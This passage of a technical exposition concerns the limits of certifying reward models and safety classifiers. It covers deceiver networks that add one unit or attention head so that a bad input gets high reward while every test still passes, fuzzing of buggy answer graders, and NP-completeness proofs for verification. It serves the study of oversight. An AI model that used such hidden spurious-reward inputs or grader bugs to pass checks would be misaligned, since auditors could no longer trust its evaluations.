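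2. For each block, build a gate that recognises it. The gate adds up the chosen bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and fires if the total equals the number of bits that should be 1.
3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight larger than all the other influences on the output combined. A positive weight forces the answer "yes" throughout the block, and a negative weight forces "no".
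4. Pick whichever answer is wrong on at least half of the block.

The new circuit behaves like the original outside its block. The blocks don't overlap, so the 2ᵗ new circuits are deceivers of the required kind. Each has one more gate than the original and no extra layers. Therefore, for every function that s gates can compute, an example certificate against circuits with s + 1 gates needs at least 2ᵗ examples. t can be as large as n, in which case the certificate must include every possible input.

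Allowing one more gate can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Two threshold gates can compute the function that outputs 1 on a string of n bits if exactly one bit is 1 or all of them are. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the smallest example certificate against other two-gate circuits has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, which is 232 for n = 20. If the other circuits may have three gates, the certificate needs all 1,048,576 inputs.

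A safety audit requires less than exact equality, because a sound classifier may flag some harmless inputs. Even so, for any unsafe input, adding one gate can stop the circuit from flagging that input without changing its output on any other input. Only a test on that input can rule this out, so tests alone certify soundness within the larger class only if they include every unsafe input.

For a ReLU reward model with one hidden layer and bits as inputs, one extra unit has the same effect. With three bits, the unit

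max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

equals 1 at the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 at the other seven. Adding 100 times this unit to the output raises the score of one input by 100 and changes no other score. (A deeper network needs one such unit per hidden layer, to carry the value through.) If the input is bad, it has become a spurious high-reward input that no other test can reveal.

### One more attention head

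Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same lower bound for a simplified transformer. An attention head lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. In their version, the head averages information from only the positions with the highest relevance score. The deceiver needs one extra head in the last layer and six extra coordinates in the list of numbers the network keeps for each position.

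Four of the coordinates mark each position as irrelevant, matching or mismatching, depending on whether its bit fits the chosen block. The head gives irrelevant positions a score of 0, matches 1 and mismatches 2. It attends only to mismatches, which carry the value 0, if there are any, and otherwise only to matches, which carry the value 1. The other two coordinates take this result to the output, where it overrides the original answer.

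Like a reward model, the network turns its numbers at the final position into a single score, and it answers according to the score's sign. But real reward models spread their attention over many positions instead of picking only the highest-scoring ones, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them. The theorem also assumes that the intended function fits into the slightly smaller network, which is plausible for a simple rule but hard to judge for "a good response".

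The larger objection is that training may never produce models that pass the tests but are wrong on other inputs. A certificate made of examples has to rule out every incorrect setting of the weights, however contrived. If training tends to produce a much narrower set of functions, far fewer examples might be enough, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether it does.

### Allowing a few mistakes

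If an auditor can accept a few mistakes, it matters a great deal whether the limit is on their number or on their share of all inputs. Each deceiver is wrong on at least half of its block, which is at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ inputs. If the auditor tolerates fewer mistakes than that, the certificate still needs 2ᵗ examples.

A three-token response from a vocabulary of 128,000 fits into 51 bits. Suppose the auditor allows up to 1,000 mistakes among the 2⁵¹ possible inputs. With t = 40, each deceiver makes at least 1,024 mistakes, so the certificate needs at least 2⁴⁰ examples, about 1.1 trillion.

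Guaranteeing an error rate of at most a fixed ε takes far fewer examples, on the order of (log |H|)/ε, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. For circuits and transformers of moderate size, this number grows only polynomially with n. But at ε = 1%, the classifier could still be wrong on over 22 trillion of the 51-bit inputs, and every one of them could be an unsafe input that it misses.

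Random testing needs even fewer inputs, because it only has to cover one network fixed before the tests, whereas the certificate has to work against every function in H at once. If about 300 random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the network's failure rate is below 1%.

### Errors in networks that learned to add

To see whether ordinary training leaves rare and scattered errors, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognise correct additions. Each input was two numbers and a proposed sum, and the network was supposed to accept only if the sum was right. The task is close to that of a constraint classifier with a perfect specification. They trained 150 networks for each number length (8, 10 and 12 bits). Each network had about 205,000 weights and also received the carries and intermediate sums during training.

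To be accepted, a network had to make no mistakes on two fixed checks, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. At 10 bits, each check contained 20,000 pairs of numbers. Each pair appeared with its correct sum and with the eleven wrong sums that differ from it by one bit, for a total of 240,000 examples per check. The accepted networks were then tested on a much larger set of new pairs.

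| Length of the numbers | Test examples | Faulty networks out of 150 | Median errors per faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks made a mistake on the same test example, so exposing all ten takes at least ten examples, and ten well-chosen ones are enough. An auditor who samples the test set at random needs 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all. The sample has to be this large because at least one network makes only one mistake in the whole test set, and sampling 95% of the examples gives only a 95% chance of including it.

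These results are consistent with the 3/n bound. If the 240,000 validation examples had been independent, finding no errors would have meant an error rate below one in 80,000. The worst of the ten networks made 29 errors in 3.1 million examples, or about one in 108,000.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tried a smaller test set, keeping only the correct sums and the sums with an error in one of the top three bits. At 10 bits, this third of the test set contained 90% of the inputs on which some network had failed. But at 12 bits, one faulty network made no mistakes on the reduced set, so an auditor who tested nothing else would have passed it.

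Choosing the ten examples well required first running the full test to find the errors. The other 140 networks at that length aren't proved correct, because the test set covers only about 3 million of the 2 billion possible inputs. The experiment shows that errors can be rare and scattered without anyone planting them, but it doesn't show that certificates for trained networks must grow exponentially.

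### Looking for failures on purpose

Directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Software engineers have long used a similar method called fuzzing, in which one program generates many odd inputs to try to break another. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to programs that grade a model's answers, to find bugs in these programs before any model trains against them.

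Ray wrote graders for mathematics answers, structured commands to other software, and short programs. Each grader had a strict version and one with deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting any response that contains the right number. The buggy graders accepted 83% of the generated wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. A search that used only the rewards found a wrong answer that the mathematics grader accepted within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them.

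Fuzzing also showed which repairs mattered. Restricting the mathematics grader to a clearly marked final answer cut its false acceptance rate from 83% to 23%, and stricter reading of numbers removed the rest. The strict graders accepted no wrong answers. Ray points out that this result covers only the generated cases, and that the strict grader is only a stand-in for correctness. Fuzzing can therefore show that a grader is faulty, but it can't certify that a grader is correct.

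In one of Ray's results, an existing tool for checking structured commands accepted none of the 80 wrong ones because it could not parse any of them. The test never reached the checks it was supposed to examine, so the tool's clean record is not evidence that those checks work.

These were short programs with planted bugs, and failures are harder to find in a learned reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for them by using the reward model's scores to steer a language model. They first train the language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the search picks one that the reward model scores highly, with some weight on fluency. If the reward model scores the finished response above the good response to the same prompt, the search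 has found a failure.

The method found such failures reasonably often, though random edits and prompted rewrites could find them too. It had a clearer advantage in finding the opposite mistake, good responses with low scores. Retraining on the discovered failures made the reward models more robust, on average, to changes such as misspelling or repeating harmful words. But each retrained model is a new function whose failures are again unknown.

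An unsuccessful search can count as evidence. Kaur proposes measuring how often the same search succeeds against a model known to have the defect and against an acceptable one. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time against the defective model and 10% against the acceptable one. The search is then nine times as likely to find nothing if the model is acceptable. To get equally strong evidence that failures occur once in 2,000 inputs rather than once in 1,000, an auditor would need about 4,400 random tests without a failure.

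The percentages are illustrative, and in practice someone has to measure them. An auditor could plant spurious high-reward inputs in a copy of the reward model and count how often the search finds them, but natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Auditors who see more than the answers

All these lower bounds apply to an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs, and a little extra information can greatly change the number of tests needed. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how to test whether a classifier's answers depend on one feature, such as a home postcode in a loan decision. Random testing needs about 3/ε pairs of inputs to detect, with 95% confidence, a dependence that appears in a fraction ε of pairs.

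Suppose the classifier is linear and its owner also reveals, for one query, the nearest input that gets a different answer. The line between the two inputs points in the direction of the weights. If both inputs have the same postcode, the postcode's weight is zero and the classifier's answers never depend on it. One query is therefore enough to check whether the classifier uses the postcode, provided the owner tells the truth.

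*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on auditing for hidden conditions that almost never arise during testing, whether auditors fix their tests in advance or adapt them. It also proves that probing a model's internals can get around these limits. Probing is still statistical, so it gives a better estimate of the risk rather than a proof.

Reading the weights can give a proof. The toast network with its diamond has seven ReLU units, so it has at most 128 activation patterns. A computer can solve the linear program for each pattern in well under a second and will find the violation that three million random tests might miss.

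## Why is finding a spurious high-reward input NP-complete?

Checking every activation pattern is practical for the seven-unit toast network but not for networks with hundreds of units. A cleverer method might avoid listing the patterns, but a proof using little more than school algebra shows that any method that is fast on every ReLU network would also solve satisfiability fast, so P would equal NP.

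The exact problem is as follows.

- Given: a ReLU network R whose weights are fractions, a box X of inputs that all count as bad, and a threshold τ.
- Question: is there an x in X with R(x) > τ?

A yes answer means that R has a spurious high-reward input. Declaring a whole box bad is about the simplest possible specification, and it fits the toast example, where the bad inputs (speed of at least ¾) form a box of their own. A verifier that accepts more elaborate specifications must also handle this one, so its problem is at least as hard.

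The proof has two halves: membership in NP, and hardness, which means that every problem in NP reduces to this one.

### The evidence for a yes answer

The evidence is an activation pattern, one bit per ReLU unit, and it can be a lucky guess.

For the toast network with τ = 1.5, the two bits "first unit on, second unit off" are enough. A checker turns them into inequalities:

- x₁ + x₂ − ½ ≥ 0, because the first unit is on
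- 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 0, because the second is off
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and ¾ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, because the input must be bad

Under this pattern, R equals 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. Maximising R subject to the inequalities is a linear program, and the maximum is 2, at half grip and full speed. This exceeds 1.5, so the checker accepts.

A wrong guess cannot make the checker accept incorrectly, because the checker accepts only when the linear program has found an input whose actual score is above τ. For example, if the guess is "both units off", the inequalities require x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½ and x₂ ≥ ¾, which is impossible, so the checker rejects.

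The same method works for deep networks. The checker treats every unit's output as an extra variable. If the pattern marks a unit as on, its weighted sum z must be at least 0 and its output equals z. If the unit is off, z must be at most 0 and the output is 0. The two cases overlap only at z = 0, where both give an output of 0. The resulting linear program is about as large as the network, so the checker can solve it in polynomial time.

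Linear programs don't normally allow strict inequalities such as R(x) > τ, but the checker can maximise R and compare the result with τ. If the specification itself contains strict inequalities, such as "speed above ¾" instead of "at least ¾", the checker can use a trick from Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. The checker requires each strict inequality to hold by a margin of at least δ, and maximises δ. The original inequalities have a solution exactly when the maximum δ is above zero.

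### The gap in the original proof

It seems more natural to offer the bad input itself as evidence, as the original proof did. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier of that name and tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. They argued in an appendix that the problem is in NP because a checker can run the network on the violating input and look at the output.

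That argument doesn't show that the evidence is short, as NP requires. An input to a ReLU network is a list of real numbers, and for some networks every violating input might take an astronomical number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the 2017 proof doesn't rule this out. They didn't dispute the result, and they repaired the proof by using the activation pattern as evidence.

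The worry is worth taking seriously because a corresponding problem occurs in training. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that some data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, so a written-out list of weights can't always serve as evidence that a perfect fit exists.

For violating inputs, the worry turns out to be unfounded. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, derived the missing bound from a standard fact: a linear program with rational coefficients that has a best solution also has one that takes only polynomially many digits to write. The reason is that the maximum occurs at a corner of the region, and a corner is the solution of N linear equations in N unknowns. Cramer's rule writes each unknown as a ratio of two determinants. If the coefficients are whole numbers of at most b bits, each determinant has at most about

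bN + ½ N log₂ N

bits. For 150 unknowns and 16-bit coefficients that is around 2,900 bits, or less than 400 bytes. So a short violating input exists whenever any violating input does, and Katz and colleagues' evidence was good after all.

Teuber and colleagues pointed out the same gap in a later proof about whether two networks give nearly equal outputs, and noted that the same repair works.

The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from finding the pattern, since everything left is easy once the pattern is fixed. The number of ReLU units therefore matters much more than the number of inputs. Sälzer and Lange note that the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of units is bounded by a constant. Their argument covers any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, including the "leaky" units in Christiano and colleagues' robot reward model.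 The evidence then records which piece each unit is on.

### Writing a formula as a network

To prove hardness, we need a fast way to turn any satisfiability problem into a question about a reward network. We only need to do this for formulas made of three-literal clauses, because satisfiability is NP-complete even for them. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or not-x₁. A clause is three literals joined by "or", and the formula is true when every clause is true. An assignment violates a clause if it makes the clause false.

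Each variable becomes one input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. Katz and colleagues computed a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Adding up the clauses and asking whether the total equals the number of clauses then amounts to asking whether the formula is true.

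This works as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, but the box also allows values in between. If every variable is ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not. The three literals in each clause then add up to 1.5, and each clause comes out as 1. Every formula would therefore appear satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues saw the danger and added a guard for each input,

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

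with ε a very small number. They required its value to lie between 0 and ε, and believed that this would force x to be close to 0 or 1. At x = ½, however, both terms are zero, which is an allowed value. Sälzer and Lange found that in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. They replaced the guard with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance from x to ½, minus ½. It is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero leaves no room for anything in between.

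That completes the hardness proof for networks with several outputs, each of which must take an exact value. A reward model has one output, which is compared with a threshold. We could adapt the guard to this case, but a more recent construction fits reward models directly because it gives in-between inputs low scores instead of forbidding them.

### Four units per clause

The construction comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, whose main subject is whether small random changes to the weights remove the hardness. Take a clause whose literals have the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, where ℓ is x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The clause contributes

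⅔ [max(0, ℓ₁ − ½) + max(0, ℓ₂ − ½) + max(0, ℓ₃ − ½)] − max(0, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 1)/3)

to the score, and R(x) is the sum of these contributions over all clauses.

The first three units pay ⅓ for each true literal. Without the fourth unit, a clause with three true literals would earn three times as much as a clause with one, and could make up for violated clauses elsewhere. The fourth unit takes back ⅓ for every true literal after the first. For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the arithmetic is:

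| Input | First three units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ⅙ | −⅙ |

So at any corner of the box, each true clause adds ⅓ to the score and each violated clause adds 0. If the formula has m clauses and the corner violates u of them, the score is (m − u)/3. The last row shows that the counterexample to the original construction now scores lower than a violated clause.

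### Why inputs between 0 and 1 never win

Rounding each coordinate of any input x in the box to 0 or 1, with ½ rounded up to 1, never lowers a clause's score. We can show this one clause at a time.

If rounding makes the clause false, all three of its literals were at most ½ before rounding, so the first three units contributed 0. The fourth unit can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding and contributes exactly 0 after it.

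Suppose instead that rounding makes the clause true. Let k be the number of its literals that were at least ½, let A be the sum of their values, and let B be the sum of the rest. The first three units added (2A − k)/3. The fourth subtracted at least (A + B − 1)/3. The contribution was therefore at most

(2A − k)/3 − (A + B − 1)/3 = (A − k − B + 1)/3.

Each of the k literals is at most 1, so A − k is at most 0, and B can't be negative. The contribution was at most ⅓ before rounding and is exactly ⅓ after.

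For example, the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) contributes 0.267 − 0.067 = 0.2 at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Rounding to (1, 0, 0) raises its contribution to 0.333.

Since no clause loses, the total score doesn't fall, and some corner of the box attains the maximum. This gives Soltanalian's identity:

max R = (m − the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates)/3.

Soltanalian proves the same result slightly differently, by summing each variable's distance from its nearest endpoint, and also tests it on 18 random formulas. The networks built from these formulas had 72 to 188 ReLU units. A general-purpose optimiser that was not given the formulas found the predicted maximum every time, up to rounding errors in the fifteenth decimal place.

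### A threshold of 2.5

With three variables there are eight possible clauses that use each variable once:

- (x₁ or x₂ or x₃)
- (x₁ or x₂ or not-x₃)
- (x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃)
- (x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃)
- (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₃)
- (not-x₁ or x₂ or not-x₃)
- (not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃)
- (not-x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃)

Each assignment violates exactly one of the eight clauses. For example, setting all three variables to false violates the first, and setting them all to true violates the last. A formula containing all eight clauses is therefore unsatisfiable, and its 32-unit network scores 7/3, about 2.33, at every corner of the box. By the rounding argument, the network never scores higher anywhere in the box.

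If a second copy of (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₃) replaces the first clause, the corner (0, 0, 0) satisfies every clause and scores 8/3, about 2.67. The corner (1, 0, 0) violates both copies and scores 2. The other six corners still score 7/3.

So "the reward never exceeds 2.5" is true of the first network and false of the second. Anyone who can decide whether that statement holds can tell which of the two formulas is satisfiable. With eight corners to look at, this is no great feat. But the same construction works for any number of clauses, with the threshold at

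τ = (m − ½)/3.

If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum is m/3, which is above τ. If it isn't, every assignment violates at least one clause, and the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3, which is below τ. For m = 8 the threshold is 2.5.

The network is quick to build because it has only 4m ReLU units, each with at most three inputs, and all its weights are simple fractions between −1 and 1. A fast procedure for deciding whether a ReLU reward model has a spurious high-reward input would therefore give a fast procedure for satisfiability. This shows that the problem is NP-hard, which completes the proof that it is NP-complete.

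A verifier that returns its counterexample also lets us find an assignment that satisfies the formula. Rounding the counterexample gives a corner that scores at least as high, and therefore above τ, and this corner is the assignment.

The argument also works for problems without clauses. Soltanalian describes a network for the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Each point gets an input between 0 and 1, and each line uses two ReLU units to add the distance between the inputs at its two ends to the score. If we fix all the inputs except one, the score is convex in that input (its curve never bends downwards), so setting the input to 0 or 1, whichever scores higher, never lowers the score. The highest score is therefore again at a corner, and it equals the number of lines that the best split cuts, which is 2 for a triangle.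 Deciding whether a split can cut a given number of lines is another classic NP-complete problem.

### From clauses to real reward models

A formula with 128 clauses needs 512 ReLU units and at most 384 inputs. The trainable part of the reward model in *OR Else* has one layer of 512 units and takes 2,048 inputs, so a network of that shape could encode any such formula. However, ordinary satisfiability solvers can solve formulas this small almost instantly. NP-completeness concerns how the work grows as networks get larger, and it doesn't imply that the problem is hard for any one network of fixed size.

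A second difficulty is that the box in the theorem contains every combination of input values within its limits. That may be reasonable for a robot with independent sensor readings. But the inputs to the network in *OR Else* are numbers that a language model computes from text, and a box of such numbers contains many combinations that no text produces. The theorem covers auditing the whole box. To conclude that auditing actual responses is equally hard, one would have to show that the language model can produce the relevant corners of the box.

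Nobody would design a reward model around a satisfiability formula, and Soltanalian states that the hardness result concerns worst-case networks and doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on trained ones. But training on preferences doesn't by itself rule out weights that encode one. If people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores of the eight-clause network, that network would have the lowest possible expected loss. Human preferences may be far more regular than that, but a theorem about trained reward models would need to state the regularity as an assumption and then prove that it makes verification easier.

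### Certification and constraint classifiers

Certifying a reward model means deciding whether it has no spurious high-reward inputs. This is the complement of deciding whether one exists, which is NP-complete, so certification is coNP-complete.

Constraint classifiers need only a change of sign. Suppose every input in the box is unsafe, and let

C(x) = σ(2.5 − R(x)),

with a flagging threshold of t = ½. The classifier misses an input when C(x) is below ½, which happens exactly when R(x) exceeds 2.5. With the first eight-clause formula, the lowest value of C anywhere in the box is σ(⅙), about 0.54, and the classifier is sound. With the second, C is about 0.46 at (0, 0, 0), and that input gets through. Finding an unsafe input that a ReLU classifier misses is therefore NP-complete, and proving the classifier sound is coNP-complete.

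The problem is no harder in principle if several linear inequalities, rather than a box, describe the unsafe inputs, because the inequalities can be added to the linear program. But the set of unsafe inputs rarely has either form.

### Short counterexamples and long proofs

In one sense, finding a counterexample and proving that there is none are equally hard, because a procedure that always decides correctly whether a counterexample exists settles both questions. The two answers differ in the evidence that can support them.

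Suppose safety claims were as easy to check as counterexamples, so that every network whose reward never exceeds τ had a polynomial-length certificate that a computer could check in polynomial time. The reduction turns any unsatisfiable formula into such a network, which would then have a short certificate. Anyone given the formula and the certificate could rebuild the network, check the certificate, and conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Since every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, NP would equal coNP.

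If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some safe reward networks have no short proof of safety in any format. A developer could be right that such a network is safe but have no proof short enough for an outsider to check.

Many safe networks have short certificates. For the first eight-clause network, halving the box along each variable gives eight smaller boxes. All inputs in a smaller box round to the same corner, so one known clause contributes at most 0 and the other seven at most ⅓ each. Eight lines of arithmetic, one per smaller box, prove that the score never exceeds 7/3. If we add 1,000 clauses about 500 other variables, the full box has 2⁵⁰³ corners, but the same eight lines still prove that at least one clause contributes at most 0. The score is therefore at most 1,007/3, below the 1,007.5/3 threshold for 1,008 clauses, so the larger network is also safe.

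Verification is difficult for formulas in which no small group of clauses is contradictory on its own. Cutting the box in half along each of 100 variables gives about 10³⁰ pieces. Good verifiers stop cutting a piece once it is clearly safe, but no known rule for cutting keeps the number of pieces small for every formula.

The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues illustrate the difference in practice. One of their requirements had the form discussed here: the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 when another aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 1.5 million case splits, about 37,000 per network. Each split divides the problem into one case where a unit is on and one where it is off. Reluplex also found a counterexample to a different requirement on one of these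 networks, consisting of five numbers: a distance, two angles and two speeds.

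## Do smaller networks, approximate answers or random noise make it easier?

The NP-completeness theorem covers ReLU networks of every size and shape, and it concerns exact answers. Most versions of three possible workarounds fail: accepting only small reward models, estimating the highest score, and relying on randomness in real weights to break up the contrived structure of the hard cases. The exceptions are networks with both few inputs and few layers, and regions in which few units can switch on or off.

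### One hidden layer

The clause networks of the previous section had only one hidden layer, so low depth alone doesn't make verification easier. The original hardness proof by Katz and colleagues needed several outputs, and a 2018 proof by Weng, Zhang and colleagues for a single output needed many layers. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for one hidden layer and one output, which is the shape of the trainable part of the reward model in *OR Else*.

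They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has a positive output anywhere. The reduction starts from a set of points joined by lines, where each line has a whole-number weight that may be negative. The question is whether the points can form two groups such that the lines between the groups have a positive total weight. The reduction uses the graph-splitting network from the previous section, with each line's term multiplied by its weight:

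R(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the lines. If one group's inputs are 1 and the other's are 0, the score is the weight of that cut.

If every cut has weight zero or less, inputs with other values can't give a positive score either. For example, suppose points a, b and c have weight 2 between a and b, −3 between b and c, and 1 between a and c. At the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9. The same score can be computed from the gaps between the sorted inputs. A gap of 0.5 separates a from the other two points, and that cut has weight 3. A gap of 0.3 separates c from the other two, and that cut has weight −2. The total is 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. Every score is a sum of cut weights multiplied by gaps, and gaps are never negative, so a score can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

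This network has no constants, so halving every input halves the score. If the score is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero, and adding constants can move this behaviour from zero to any other point. The problem therefore stays hard for any threshold and any region that contains a small ball. In the worst case, auditing a tiny box around one robot state is no easier than auditing all states.

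Checking whether two reward models give the same score on every input is easy when each has one hidden layer. A computer can subtract one model from the other, which gives another network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that network bends its graph along one flat boundary. The computer then groups the units that share a boundary, checks that their bends cancel, and checks that the remaining linear function is zero. With two hidden layers, detecting a difference is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026).

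### Four units per layer

Narrow networks can still be hard to verify if they are deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four ReLU units in each layer, but any number of layers. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs zero is NP-complete.

A network with one input has to read a whole true-or-false assignment from the digits of a single number. The construction uses base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To read the first digit, the network computes a function that equals 1 up to x = ½, rises steadily to 3 at x = ¾, and stays there. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the digit brings the next digit to the front, which here gives 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, whose first digit is 3. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between ½ and ¾ in which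 the function can rise. Binary digits wouldn't work because the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and the output of a ReLU network can't jump.

The network scans the digits once per clause and counts the violated clauses. To detect inputs that encode no assignment, it also repeatedly replaces x with 4x − 1 if the first digit is 1, 4x − 3 if it is 3, and 1 otherwise. After n repetitions, the result is zero only at the 2ⁿ valid codes, which for n = 2 are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. This step has jumps, so the real network uses very steep ramps in their place. The ramps create a few false zeros, but all lie close to shorter codes, which another part of the network completes to valid ones.

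Adding the result to the number of violated clauses gives an output N(x) that reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise never falls below ½. A reward model R(x) = ½ − N(x) with threshold ¼ therefore has a spurious high-reward input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (Here every input counts as bad.)

| Units per layer | Valid codes only | Every input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
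| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Width 1 is easy because the output can only ever rise or only ever fall, so each layer adds at most one bend.

The ramps are very steep. For 10 variables and 40 clauses, the formula in the proof makes them about 10⁻¹⁴⁸² wide, which is far too small for an ordinary 64-bit number to represent. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and no trained network has weights that produce ramps this steep.

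A robot's controller runs in a loop, and its designers may want a proof about the whole loop. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, take a network of width 4 and feed its output back in as its next input. They show that such a loop can simulate any computer program, while one of its four numbers permanently flags any input with an invalid digit. The difficulty of deciding whether the loop can reach a given region within T steps depends on how large T may be:

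- If T is no larger than the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete.
- If T is an ordinary decimal or binary number, a short description allows exponentially many steps. The question is then complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, which provably contains problems that have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- With no limit on T, no algorithm can answer it in every case.

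A reward model that scores a short clip in one pass falls under the first case. The other cases concern claims such as "this robot never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs".

### Few inputs and few layers

These hard networks are either shallow with many inputs or very deep. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 512 units, that is at most 131,329 pieces, compared with 2⁵¹² conceivable activation patterns. The algorithm lists the pieces and solves one linear program on each. With d inputs, the number of pieces grows roughly as nᵈ. A second hidden layer can cut every piece again, so h hidden layers can give roughly n^(hd) pieces.

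For a single hidden layer, we can even do without the linear programs. The eight-clause network has three inputs and 32 units. Its maximum over the box lies at a point where three planes meet, and there are only 38 planes to choose from, one for each unit and one for each of the box's six faces. That leaves

38 × 37 × 36 / 6 = 8,436

candidates. Soltanalian used this method to find the exact maximum of thousands of such networks with slightly altered weights, discarding candidates outside the box and evaluating the rest.

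The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of inputs because d is in the exponent. With 512 units in one layer, three inputs give at most 22 million pieces, but ten can give about 3 × 10²⁰. A running time such as 2ᵈ × n² would be far better, at about 270 million steps for ten inputs. Parameterized complexity theory distinguishes these two kinds of growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed power of the input size, however fast f grows.

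The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues gives strong evidence that verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether you can choose one person from each of k groups so that all k know each other. Every known algorithm for this has k in the exponent of its running time, and most theorists believe that no algorithm can avoid it.

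The network has one input per group. Every person gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. The score is a sum of two kinds of terms, each between 0 and 1:

- For each group, a term with a narrow peak at each member's number.
- For each pair of groups, a term with a narrow ridge wherever the two inputs add up to the sum for two people who know each other.

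With three groups there are six terms. If three suitable people exist, their numbers give a score of 6. If the score is above 5 anywhere, all six terms must be positive there. Each input is then close to one person's number, and each pair of inputs is close to the sum for a pair of acquaintances. Because all the sums differ, the acquaintances in these pairs must be the same people the individual inputs match, so they form a solution. Therefore, if there is no solution, the score never exceeds 5.

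A group of k people thus needs only k inputs, while the clause construction needed one per variable. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would give one for the clique problem. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so listing the pieces is close to the best method. The evidence against a faster method gets stronger with each added hidden layer. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input.

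With the 2,048 inputs in *OR Else*, the bound of nᵈ is too large to be useful. Researchers often suppose that such data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. If the vectors that real text produces lay on a flat three-dimensional slice, checking 22 million pieces would be practical. But someone would first have to show that the vectors lie on such a slice, and checking even a ten-dimensional one would be impractical.

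### Few undecided units

A unit makes verification harder only if it can switch within the region under audit. In the toast-carrying network, the first unit computes x₁ + x₂ − ½. Every bad input has x₂ ≥ ¾, so this sum is at least ¼ and the unit is always on. Only the second unit is undecided, which leaves two cases:

- Second unit off (x₁ ≤ ½): the highest value of 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 is 2.
- Second unit on (x₁ ≥ ½): the highest value of 2 − 4x₁ + 2x₂ is 2.

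Two linear programs therefore prove that no bad input scores above 2.

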